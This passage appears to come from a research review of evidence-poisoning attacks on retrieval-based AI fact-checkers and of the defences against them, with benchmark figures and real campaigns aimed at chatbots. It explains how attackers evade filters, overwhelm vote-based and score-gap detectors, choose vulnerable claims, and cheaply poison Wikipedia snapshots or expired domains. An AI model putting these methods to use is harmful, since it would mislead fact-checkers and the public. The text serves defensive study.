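When all three documents are poisoned, no genuine text is left to contradict them, only the model's memory. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining correct verdicts to that memory, to the rejection of inconsistent passages, and to details that the attack failed to change. STEEL with GPT-5.4 scored 42.8% when all three documents contained instructions, but 6.3% when all three were tampered with. If the 42.8% is roughly what the model can score from memory, as it may be, the false evidence overrode most of the model's stored knowledge.

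### False evidence against the model's memory

Wan and colleagues study this conflict directly with MisBelief, a test set for which they fabricated and revised evidence for false claims. It contains 4,800 false claims from eight subject areas. Models give each claim a belief rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculate accuracy by counting any rating of 3 or lower as a correct rejection.

The table shows accuracy on the "hard" claims, which contain the subtlest distortions. The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model lost.

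| Model | No evidence | Evidence after three revisions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 25.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.9% | 19.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 35.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.6% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9% | 16.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 95.5% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 97.9% | 55.0% | 43.8% |

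All the claims in the test are false, so a model that rejected every unsupported claim would score 100% without knowing anything about them. This probably explains part of the high accuracy in the first column, since the researchers wrote the hard claims to be difficult to disprove without evidence. On the "easy" claims, which a model should be able to reject from memory, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 63.0%, so false evidence seems to have overridden some of its knowledge.

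Three rounds of revision made the evidence longer and more specific. The average piece grew from about 23 words to 51, the share that mentioned a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share that named one of five major news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these details from that of removing obvious errors.

Belief scores averaged 20.1% higher for sports than for health, which Wan and colleagues attribute to safety training that makes models more cautious about health. Five rounds of revision also reduced GPT-5's accuracy on 250 pieces of real misinformation from 96.0% to 54.4%.

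False evidence also affected the models' advice. It changed GPT-5's recommendation 29% of the time on 800 questions of the kind a social media user might ask. The rate across all claims would probably be lower, because the researchers based these questions on claims where the evidence had already misled GPT-5.

### Warning the verifier about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy called Deceptive Intent Shielding. Before the verifier reads a piece of evidence, a second model, the analyst, explains how the evidence might change people's belief in the claim. If the evidence implies that the claim is true, the analyst adds a warning.

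The warnings helped every model tested. On hard claims with evidence revised three times, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 64.4% when GPT-4.1 was the analyst. It reached 47.5% with GPT-5 as its own analyst and 40.5% with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the pattern, but defenders usually won't know which model an attacker used.

More seriously, the researchers tested the remedy only on fabricated evidence for false claims. The analyst is instructed to warn about any evidence that implies the claim is true, which includes genuine evidence for true claims. The experiments therefore can't show whether the analyst detects deception or just makes the verifier more sceptical of everything.

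A separate check by the researchers doesn't settle this either. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, directly or indirectly, but this doesn't show that it can detect an intent to deceive. To measure any harm the warnings do, the researchers would have to repeat the test with true claims and genuine evidence.

### Resisting forgeries and accepting news

The more a verifier relies on its stored knowledge over new evidence, the more forgeries it will resist, but the more genuine news it will also reject.

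A language model's memory is a poor guide to recent events. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 48.74% of a newer set. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes claims about events after the tested models' training data ended, and keeps only those that the models get wrong without evidence. A model that sticks to its first answer on these claims fails because its memory is outdated or contains nothing relevant.

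In January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, two chatbots judged the news from memory. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* within hours of the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR concludes that the chatbots had failed to search, so they had not weighed the news reports. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

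A verifier could trust its memory for events before the end of its training and retrieved evidence for later ones. This would protect well-known facts such as the release year of *Reign Over Me*. But an attacker can choose a recent event, for which there may also be little genuine evidence to compete with the forgery.

An attacker can also invent a new discovery about an old subject. One false claim in MisBelief is that X-rays of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie, the eighteenth-century claimant to the British throne, to be a woman in disguise. The analyst warned that no reputable source had reported such a finding. The warning was correct, but the analyst had seen only the claim and the evidence, so it could have raised the same objection to a real discovery made after its training.

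If a forged report reads exactly like a genuine one, a verifier that uses only the text must treat both the same way. Requiring stronger evidence then makes it accept fewer forgeries but also fewer genuine reports. Filters that remove suspicious texts before verification have the same trade-off if they also use only the text.

Independent confirmation can help separate the two. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts claims only when their chance of being true is above 50% would not accept the claim after the first report, when the chance is 29%, but would accept it after the second, when the chance is 94%. Waiting for the second report delays the acceptance of genuine news. An attacker who can make two planted reports look independent would still get the same verdict.

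## Whether planted evidence can be filtered out or outweighed

A defence against planted evidence can have three aims. Detection means identifying which retrieved texts an attacker planted. Recovery means returning the verdict the system would have given without the attack. A guarantee is a proof that the verdict will stay the same as long as the attacker plants no more than a certain number of texts.

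Suppose a system retrieves ten texts for a false claim, and three of them are planted. A filter may detect and remove all three, but if they displaced the only pages that refute the claim, the remaining seven can't settle it, and the verdict becomes Not Enough Information. A verifier can also return Refuted without identifying any planted texts if the genuine ones outweigh them. A guarantee that two planted texts won't change the verdict doesn't apply when there are three. Even when it does apply, a verdict that was wrong before the attack can stay wrong.

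### Errors prevented and errors introduced

A defence can cause errors of its own. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured this by recording answers to each question with clean and with poisoned evidence, both with and without the defence. Their systems answered questions rather than checking claims. They also adapted existing defences to a common set-up, so the original versions might perform differently.

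One of these defences, TrustRAG, filters the retrieved texts and then has the language model resolve conflicts between the texts and its own knowledge. In one test, Llama 3 8B answered 100 questions, and the attacker planted an average of one PoisonedRAG passage per question. Without a defence, 60 responses contained the attacker's false answer. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of these responses but added it to 20 that had not contained it, so the total was still 60.

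But searching for the attacker's words exaggerated the problem. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, 14 of the 20 new ones mentioned the false answer without endorsing it and questioned or rejected the planted evidence. By their reading, TrustRAG had prevented 16 errors and introduced six. According to a language model used as a judge, the number of responses endorsing the false answer fell from 35 to 11. A fact-checker that returns a fixed label avoids this counting problem, but its defences can still introduce errors.

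TrustRAG may also have made the responses less useful. On 200 questions with clean evidence, the judge could not tell whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without it. An attacker who only wants to prevent a refutation still succeeds if the defence makes the fact-checker vague.

### Rewording the claim

Attackers often put the claim or a likely search query at the front of a planted text so the retriever will select it. If the system checks a reworded version of the claim, the planted text should match it less closely.

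He and colleagues tested this defence against Fact2Fiction and PoisonedRAG, with planted texts equal to 1% of the clean evidence. They also tested a filter that clusters the retrieved texts. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack and target | No defence | Reworded claim | Clustering filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| Fact2Fiction on InFact | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |
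| PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| PoisonedRAG on InFact | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |

Rewording reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate by 3.0 points on DEFAME and 6.6 on InFact, and made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG. On DEFAME, the share of wrong verdicts of any kind under Fact2Fiction did not fall (55.8% before and 56.1% after).

Rewording the claims barely reduced the share of planted texts among those DEFAME retrieved under the Fact2Fiction attack, from 64.8% to 62.6%. This is probably because these systems retrieve texts by comparing embeddings, so exact wording matters little. Paraphrasing the claims did not weaken Abdelnabi and Fritz's planted evidence either.

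### Flagging unnatural text

Some early attacks produced strings of words that no person would write. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, can expose them. For a text of *n* words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(word | the words before it))

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Garbled text has much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can discard any text above a threshold.

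Fluent planted text defeats this filter. He and colleagues found that the perplexity scores of Fact2Fiction's texts overlapped substantially with those of genuine evidence, so no threshold would separate them well. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced a filter called RAGDefender, describes perplexity checks and paraphrasing as ineffective against PoisonedRAG.

Classifiers trained to recognise fake news did no better in *ADMIT*. One of them, FakeWatch, flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and two of 2,000 genuine ones, so its flags were usually right, but it missed more than 97% of the planted passages. FakeWatch was trained on election news, and the researchers applied it without further training to passages about science, health and climate. A detector trained for these subjects might do better.

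The researchers also tried 15 general-purpose anomaly detectors on 100 planted and 100 genuine passages about FEVER claims. The best reached 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its true accuracy may be lower, because the best of 15 detectors on a small sample probably did well partly by luck. If it were right 68% of the time on both kinds of passage, then given two planted and eight genuine passages from a search, it would flag on average 1.4 of the planted ones and 2.6 of the genuine ones.

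### Clustering the retrieved texts

A clustering filter compares the retrieved texts with each other. PoisonedRAG produces several texts that make the same point in similar words, so their embeddings lie closer together than those of genuine evidence. The filter He and colleagues tested, taken from TrustRAG, divides each set of search results into two groups and treats a tightly packed group as suspicious.

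This was the most effective of their defences. On DEFAME, it reduced the share of retrieved texts that were planted from 65.6% to 13.4% for PoisonedRAG, but only from 64.8% to 46.2% for Fact2Fiction. The researchers suggest that Fact2Fiction's texts are more varied because each one addresses a particular question about the claim.

Much of the apparent gain on DEFAME did not restore correct verdicts. The filter reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate by 16.4 points, but the share of wrong verdicts of any kind fell by only 8.6 points, from 55.8% to 47.2%. The difference between the two rates, which is the share of claims given a wrong verdict other than the one the attacker wanted, rose from 13.4% to 21.2%. In many cases the system probably moved from the attacker's verdict to an uncertain one. The filter may also have discarded genuine evidence, but the comparison does not include a run with the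 filter on and no attack, which would measure the harm the filter does by itself.

On InFact, the fail rate fell by 17.8 points, almost as much as the attack success rate did, so the same filter restored more correct verdicts there. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might make better use of the evidence left after filtering.

### GLAD and its two suspicion scores

GLAD, which Qazi and colleagues released in November 2026, also compares the retrieved texts with each other, but it treats the outliers as suspicious. The idea is that genuine texts about a claim tend to agree, while a planted text has to resemble the claim closely enough to be retrieved but contradicts the other retrieved texts.

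The filter starts with 20 retrieved sentences and gives each one two scores. The geometric score is 1 minus the sentence's average similarity to the other 19, based on their embeddings. The lexical score depends on the words the sentences share. GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by vocabulary and assumes that the largest cluster is genuine. Then:

lexical score = 0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest cluster) + 0.4 × (1 − size of the sentence's own cluster / 20)

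For example, a sentence in a cluster of four gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the second part. GLAD rescales both scores from 0 to 1 within each set of results, averages them, and keeps the ten least suspicious sentences.

The researchers tested the filter on two sets of real-world claims with evidence from web reports, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six). The next table shows results with the larger of two retrievers. "Recovered" is the share of the lost F1 that the filter restored, and a negative figure means it made performance worse.

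| Filter | Planted sentences caught, RAWFC | F1 recovered, RAWFC | Planted sentences caught, LIAR-RAW | F1 recovered, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 86% | 72.0% | 70% | 80.1% |
| Geometric score only | 78% | 42.7% | 57% | 54.2% |
| Lexical score only | 17% | −116.3% | 27% | 4.4% |
| TrustRAG's clustering | 72% | 72.6% | 54% | 70.3% |
| RAGDefender | 29% | 0.1% | 38% | 3.3% |

Across both datasets and both retrievers, GLAD caught between 70% and 86% of the planted sentences. It always discards ten of 20 sentences, and discarding ten at random would catch about half, so GLAD beat chance by roughly 20 to 36 percentage points. The lexical score alone did much worse than chance because it mostly removed genuine evidence, but adding it to the geometric score still improved the results.

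In the table, the geometric score caught slightly more planted sentences on LIAR-RAW than TrustRAG's clustering did, but recovered much less of the lost performance. Recovery can depend as much on which planted sentences a filter misses, and which genuine ones it removes, as on how many planted sentences it catches. The recovery figures for RAWFC are less reliable because the attack lowered F1 only from 0.574 to 0.533, and results varied by a similar amount between runs.

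RAGDefender caught between 27% and 38% of the planted sentences, whereas Qazi and colleagues cite a figure of 94% from its original evaluation. They attribute the drop to the type of attack, since they consider RAGDefender suited to less natural text than their own fluent sentences. However, the two figures may not measure the same thing, because they describe the 94% as an accuracy, which normally also gives credit for keeping genuine texts, while their own rate counts only the planted sentences caught. Even so, a rate below 40% is poor, since discarding half the sentences at random would catch about 50% of the planted ones.

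The main limit of the GLAD results is that the attack contaminated only the verifier's training evidence, not the evidence retrieved at test time. The experiment therefore shows that GLAD can clean training data, but not that it can protect a working fact-checker from newly planted pages. The verifier was DeBERTa, a relatively small classifier, and a large language model might respond differently to the sentences GLAD keeps.

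GLAD did little harm when there was no attack, changing F1 by at most 0.012. Operators could therefore leave it on permanently, which is useful because they rarely know when an attack is under way.

GLAD also assumes that most of the retrieved texts are genuine. When Fact2Fiction attacked DEFAME, nearly two-thirds of the retrieved texts were planted. Planted texts could then form the largest cluster, and GLAD might discard the genuine evidence as the outlier. The same could happen without an attack if many pages repeat a false story and only one exposes it. In the Sean Connery example, the page that traces the letter to a satirical website may look unlike all the others.

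### Judging passages separately

A system can limit the influence of planted texts instead of removing them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has a language model answer from each group, and combines the answers. A few planted passages can then affect only a few groups, whereas in a model that reads everything together, one planted passage may influence how the model interprets the rest. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes limiting this influence inside the model by restricting which parts of the input it can connect.

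Verdicts are simpler to combine than free-form answers because the system can count votes. *ADMIT* tested this approach by having GPT-4o judge ten passages one at a time and taking the most common verdict. With five planted passages per claim, this raised the attack's success rate by an average of 21.3 points, from about 68% to about 89%.

They suggest that genuine evidence often settles a claim only when several passages are read together. A single genuine passage may therefore get a verdict of Not Enough Information, whereas each planted passage is written to settle the claim alone. Suppose five planted passages get Supported, two genuine ones get Refuted, and three genuine ones get Not Enough Information. Supported wins the vote with five of the ten verdicts, although a careful reader of all ten passages might see that the genuine ones refute the claim.

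Two less extreme versions did better. In one, the system sorted the passages into three clusters and took a vote among the clusters. In the other, GPT-4o wrote an extra passage from memory, clustered it with the retrieved ones, and adopted the verdict of the cluster in which it was most confident. Both reduced the attack's success rate but did not stop it. The second version is vulnerable because the attacker can write passages that leave no room for doubt.

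Dahal and Xiong found that separate judgement helped when few passages were planted. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, an adapted version of RobustRAG reduced the share of responses endorsing the false answer from 42% to 20% when there was an average of one planted passage per question. With five planted passages, the system using RobustRAG still endorsed the false answer on 57% of the 79 questions used to compare it with TrustRAG, which did so on 3%. The system retrieved only five passages, so the planted ones could fill every group.

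### What a guarantee covers

Voting has one advantage that filters lack, which is that it can support a proof. Suppose the system judges each passage separately. In the worst case, a planted passage takes the place of one that voted for the leading verdict and votes for the runner-up instead, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading verdict has *n*₁ votes on clean evidence and the runner-up has *n*₂, then *a* planted passages cannot change the result as long as:

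*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*a*

With eight votes for Refuted, one for Supported and one for Not Enough Information, Refuted leads by seven, so three planted passages cannot change the verdict, but four can. This simplifies the idea, since RobustRAG uses more elaborate methods to combine written answers.

Such guarantees offer little protection against the attacks in *ADMIT*. By this formula, even if all ten clean passages agreed, the verdict would be safe against only four planted ones, and *ADMIT* used five. Most claims also have much less evidence than that. About 83% of FEVER claims rest on a single sentence, so most of the passages retrieved for them would be inconclusive, and the vote would return Not Enough Information even without an attack. Ignoring inconclusive votes would restore the correct verdict, but a single planted passage could then tie or win the vote.

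A guarantee against planted evidence is strongest for widely reported facts, which ten passages may independently confirm, and weakest for obscure or very recent claims, which are also the easiest to attack.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) presents a newer method with a proof of robustness. It draws several small subsets from the retrieved texts and combines their representations, so that subsets without planted texts can outweigh the others. By default, its tests retrieve eight texts, draw subsets of three, and limit planted texts to 20% of the results, which rounds down to one text. A random subset then has a 62.5% chance of containing no planted text, but with four planted texts the chance would be about 7%. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, planted texts made up 96% of what the system retrieved.

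A guarantee holds as long as the number of planted texts stays within its bound, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because the proof covers any text the attacker might write. But an operator can't know how many of the retrieved texts are planted, so they can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular verdict.

### Weighing sources by reliability and independence

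All the filters described so far judge texts by their content. A system could also consider who published a text, when it appeared and whether other sources independently confirm it. An attacker can imitate a news agency's style in seconds, but publishing on the agency's own website would require hacking the site or getting help from an insider.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) applies part of this idea to web search. It looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict each other, giving more weight to those that rank higher in the search results. A planted page far down the list is therefore unlikely to be used. But if an attacker gets a page to the top, as Shah and Ozgur assumed in their experiment with a single false article, the method gives that page more weight.

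Independence is harder to assess. If a system counted each publisher only once, five planted passages on one website would count as one. The same passages on five websites would still count five times unless the system could tell that they had a common origin. Registering several domains is cheap, so the system would also need to consider how long each site has existed or whether it has a record of accurate reporting. These checks would give less weight to new but honest sources, which may be the first to report an event.

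Very little evidence shows how well checking sources would work against planted texts. None of the defences that He and colleagues tested considered who had published the evidence. *ADMIT* acknowledges that real fact-checking systems use the source, publisher and date to judge credibility, and that its attack does not deal with these signals. It also does not test detectors based on a text's origin. The attacks might therefore succeed less often than the published rates suggest against a system that checks sources well.

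Warning a model that its evidence might be unreliable can make it more likely to endorse a false answer. Dahal and Xiong added such a warning to the instructions for Llama 3 8B. With an average of one planted passage per question, the share of responses endorsing the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on the other. The reason is unclear, and a larger model might have followed the instruction better. Warnings from a separate analyst model did help in the MisBelief experiments, although those included only false claims.

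### Ten planted texts against one filter

A detection rate that sounds high can still leave a system exposed when the attacker plants several texts. Suppose a filter catches 80% of planted texts, and whether it catches one has no bearing on whether it catches another. With ten planted texts:

chance that it catches all ten = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

On average, two planted texts would get through. The filter would have to catch 99% of planted texts to reduce the chance of any getting through to about 10%.

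A single planted text is often enough to produce the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong planted an average of five passages per question on Natural Questions, 92 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer, and in 91 of those cases at least one of the passages could produce it alone. The 89% is not an attack success rate, because a text that gets past the filter still has to be retrieved and sway the verifier, and genuine evidence may outweigh it. A single *ADMIT* passage among ten retrieved ones succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o.

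The calculation also assumes that the filter catches or misses each text independently, which is unlikely because the same attacker usually writes all ten with the same model and for the same purpose. With the same 80% catch rate, the chance of any text getting through would be only 20% if the texts were so alike that the filter caught either all or none of them, but 100% if the filter always missed exactly two of the ten.

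Planted texts can also make each other harder to detect. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that flag irregular patterns in the retriever's relevance scores, such as a large gap between one text and the rest. When a detector raised an alarm, the system declined to answer. They set the detection threshold to give false alarms on about 1% of clean results. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage per question on average, but none of 96 when there were five.

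The detectors were worse at catching attacks with five planted passages than attacks with one. A single planted passage probably stands out because it matches the question much better than the genuine texts do. When planted passages fill all five places, their scores are similar, so there is no gap to detect. Detection also fell with another language model, Mistral 7B, where one of the detectors caught 78 of 80 successful attacks that used one passage but none of 100 that used five.

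GLAD has a different problem when there are many planted sentences. It removes exactly ten of the 20 retrieved sentences, so if 11 are planted, at least one remains however good the suspicion scores are.

### Attacks that lack a defence

In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted defences for 13 of 53 known attacks on automated fact-checking. The defences covered 10 of the 38 attacks on claims, 2 of the 13 on evidence, and 1 of the 2 that construct misleading claim–evidence pairs.

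Planted evidence was even less well defended against than the total suggests, because neither of the two evidence attacks with a defence plants false documents. One adds real search results that neither support nor refute the claim, and the other removes details from true evidence, as Atanasova and colleagues did. But the survey counted only defences designed for fact-checking, so it leaves out general ones such as RobustRAG that a fact-checker could adopt.

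*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (July 2026) suggests that the gap had narrowed but not closed. It groups attacks on evidence into eight types and finds no defence aimed specifically at five of them, including attacks that need only one document and those that work across many queries. The two surveys use different categories, so comparing their counts does not directly measure progress.

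Some defences in the later survey trace a wrong answer back to the document that caused it. This can help an operator delete planted texts and protect later checks. But someone first has to notice that the answer was wrong, and readers may already have seen it by then.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. He et al. did not adapt Fact2Fiction to paraphrasing, perplexity checks or clustering, and *ADMIT* reused the same passages against every defence, without rewriting them to win a vote or avoid a detector. These defences therefore failed, or only partly succeeded, against attackers who weren't trying to evade them.

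The same is true of GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that this is the easier test. They suggest that an attacker who knew of the filter could use the same vocabulary as the genuine texts while staying close to them in meaning. Since the code is public, the attacker could also run a copy of the filter and plant only the sentences it keeps. GLAD's scores depend on the other retrieved sentences, so the attacker would have to guess them, but a web search like the one in *ADMIT* could provide a fair approximation.

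Two of the defences were tested against attackers who knew about them. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) presents a filter that uses a language model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input affects the output. Attackers who adapted their text to this filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% in the worst setting. These rates are higher than those of existing attacks against the filter, but lower than those of attacks against an undefended system. The experiment used 20 questions per dataset and favoured ones on which attacks had already worked, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample. Adapting the text also took a long time and a lot of computing power.

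*ReliabilityRAG* found that attack text adapted to its defence was more likely to get past the check for contradictions, but did less damage to an undefended system than the original attack. This trade-off makes sense if avoiding contradiction means stating the false answer less directly. It may be weaker in fact verification, where a small change of emphasis can reverse a verdict. For example, the *ADMIT* passage about the Dutch capital misled the proxy verifier while contradicting very little of the genuine evidence.

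## What benchmark results imply for a verifier facing a motivated attacker

Researchers who test planted evidence usually control the collection they attack. *ADMIT* used offline copies of its benchmarks' collections, and He and colleagues added their texts to AVeriTeC's stored web pages. Neither study published false text on the live web. This avoided misleading the public, but it also meant the simulated attacker did not have to get the text into the collection, as a real one would.

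Whether such attacks threaten a working fact-checker depends on five premises:

1. The attacker can publish text where the verifier searches.
2. The retriever selects that text.
3. The text changes the verdict.
4. The attacker knows the claim in advance or can guess it.
5. The attacker expects to gain more than the attack costs.

Benchmarks test the third premise thoroughly and the second in part. They assume the first and fourth and mostly ignore the fifth.

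An attack's chance of success in practice can be much lower than the published rate. Suppose that a planted text changes the verdict 60% of the time once the system retrieves it. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting a page into the search index and a 30% chance that the search then returns it, the attack succeeds on 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9% of claims. An attacker who needs one particular verdict would probably fail, but one who targets 1,000 claims would still change about 90.

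### Whether an attacker can reach the evidence

Ou and colleagues argue that few attackers can manipulate the evidence used by systems that search the live web, because doing so typically requires tampering with an archive, a knowledge base or a search index. But *ADMIT* and a paper by He and colleagues point out that many evidence collections draw on sites the public can edit.

The objection holds for most camouflaging, which has to replace pages that other people control, but planting only takes a new page.

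One approach in Ou and colleagues' attack rewords a claim so that the search returns irrelevant, low-quality or misleading pages. This can work only if such pages are already online. An attacker could also combine rewording with planted evidence by using the same invented name in the claim and in a planted page, so that few genuine pages match the search.

Wikipedia has a long record of manipulation. Besides the Croatian edition, Du and colleagues cite employees of a medical device company who edited articles to give an optimistic view of treatments that used its product. Editors can reverse such changes, but a verifier that searches a stored copy may still have the false version. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues explain that Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to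 the minute when a given article will be copied and edit it just before. The snapshot then keeps the edit even if an editor removes it from the live page soon after.

Their other method uses expired domains. The index of a large web dataset often stays the same for years, even after some of the sites it lists have shut down, so an attacker can buy an abandoned domain and put new content at the old address. Qazi and colleagues estimate that poisoning widely used collections in these ways costs under $60. People already routinely buy expired domains to exploit the trust still attached to them, which is a problem for any verifier that trusts a site because of its age.

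These two methods target AI training datasets. They show that inserting text into a stored collection can be cheap, but not that the text would rank well in a live search or change a verdict.

An operator can undermine the first premise by searching only trusted sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. As the title indicates, carefully chosen evidence can also make verdicts more accurate. However, a curated collection is least likely to cover a claim that appeared this morning, so the verifier becomes more secure but returns Not Enough Information more often.

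### Whether a search returns the planted text

Retrievers easily find planted text on benchmarks. *ADMIT* tested four retrievers that each returned five passages per claim. When the attacker planted five passages per claim, the retrievers returned 77% of them on average, and 92% when each planted passage began with likely search queries.

These retrievers consider only how well a text matches the query. Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites, and try to demote spam, so an attacker can't copy a query to the top of a new page and expect the page to rank first. This part of Ou and colleagues' objection is sound.

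Attackers can buy help from companies that do generative engine optimisation, which means getting a client's pages retrieved and cited by AI systems. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) counts more than 50 such companies and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025. The services may not work, but a propaganda agency evidently wouldn't have to develop the techniques itself.

An attacker's page ranks more easily in a data void, where few other pages compete. Its text must also address the specific claim, since ordinary news articles had little effect on Du and colleagues' verifiers.

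### Campaigns aimed at chatbots

Internal documents show that at least one organisation has planned to influence chatbots through the pages they retrieve. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 documents from the Social Design Agency. The United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned this Russian organisation for supporting Kremlin disinformation campaigns. The agency planned websites in several languages, including imitations of Wikipedia, to attract search traffic and sway chatbots. The plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and hundreds of edits a month. At least three of the Wikipedia imitations went online before the hosting provider blocked them.

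The documents are strong evidence of an intent to influence chatbots, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

Three tests from 2026 measured how chatbots answer questions about claims from such campaigns. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation linked to the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. In one example from the report, described in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Mistral model confirmed a false story linking senior Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining at state power stations.

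GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deals with claims on Kremlin-aligned sites that mainstream outlets had covered little or not at all, such as the claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. For the third test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, to write two questions about each of 15 false stories. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true.

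| Test | Subject of the questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Stories from one Russian operation | Five models, 3,000 answers in total | 16.6% served the operation's aim, 52% refuted the story |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, 128 answers each | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |
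| NPR | 15 stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots, 30 questions each | About three-quarters debunked the story |

NPR's result is the best evidence that these campaigns often fail. The chatbots searched the web and usually rejected the false stories, even though half the questions invited them to agree. They also challenged the stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The short AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories.

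Differences in news coverage probably explain much of the gap between NPR's results and GDI's. A false story about the shelling of a famous monastery soon attracts accurate reporting, but a false report about a small village may not. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The scoring also differed, since NPR counted muddled answers as failures and GDI included claims that were contested rather than known to be false.

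None of the headline figures shows what the models would have said if the false pages had not existed. A model may repeat a story because the question takes it for granted. *Haversack of RAG*, a critique of the Demos report published on the security blog flyingpenguin, agrees that chatbots accept the premise of leading questions about one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia designed the sites to deceive AI models. Some of the evidence for such a design is indeed weak. Miller reports that 98% of the pages the Demos team audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but many ordinary websites allow this too.

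GDI came closest to isolating the effect of the pages. In a small test on Claude, GDI blocked 191 sites from the search results, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Other sites may also have repeated the same claims, since the Demos team found 437 different links to one operation's content.

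Evidence that a campaign meant to influence AI systems and evidence that it did so therefore mostly come from different campaigns. The Pravda network is a partial exception. NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that the network deliberately floods the web with Kremlin narratives to reach language models, but Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the kind of false claim it spreads. All of these tests used general chatbots. They show that campaigns can get false text into AI answers, but they don't measure how often a dedicated fact-checker on a social media platform would return the wrong verdict.

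### The attacker's choice of claims

The fourth premise is easiest to satisfy when the attacker also makes the claim. A company that advertises a false health benefit knows what a fact-checker will look up, and it can publish the supporting pages before the advertisement runs.

Attacking someone else's claim is harder. He et al. give the example of a candidate's statement in a presidential debate. The attacker learns the wording at the same moment as the fact-checkers and would have to write pages and get them indexed before the first verdicts appear. The attack could still affect people who ask about the statement later.

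For an attacker, the exact wording of a claim matters less than timing, because planted evidence often still works when the claim is paraphrased. Someone who expects an accusation of misconduct can also guess its substance long before a newspaper prints it.

Benchmarks may understate the danger because they usually select claims without regard to how easy each is to attack, whereas an attacker can pick the easy ones. *ADMIT*'s success rate on FEVER, for example, ranged from 52% on claims that GPT-4o judged correctly with and without evidence to 98% on those it could not settle either way. An attacker could find the unsettled claims by first running candidates through a similar model.

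### Costs and gains

An attack makes financial sense if:

*p* × *G* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of getting the desired verdict, *G* is what that verdict is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the full cost. With the 9% chance from the earlier example and a cost of $200, the verdict would have to be worth more than about $2,200. A false "Supported" on a product claim could easily be worth that to a company. Hardly anyone would value a false verdict on the founding year of a wrestling event that highly, so many FEVER claims are poor examples of what real attackers want.

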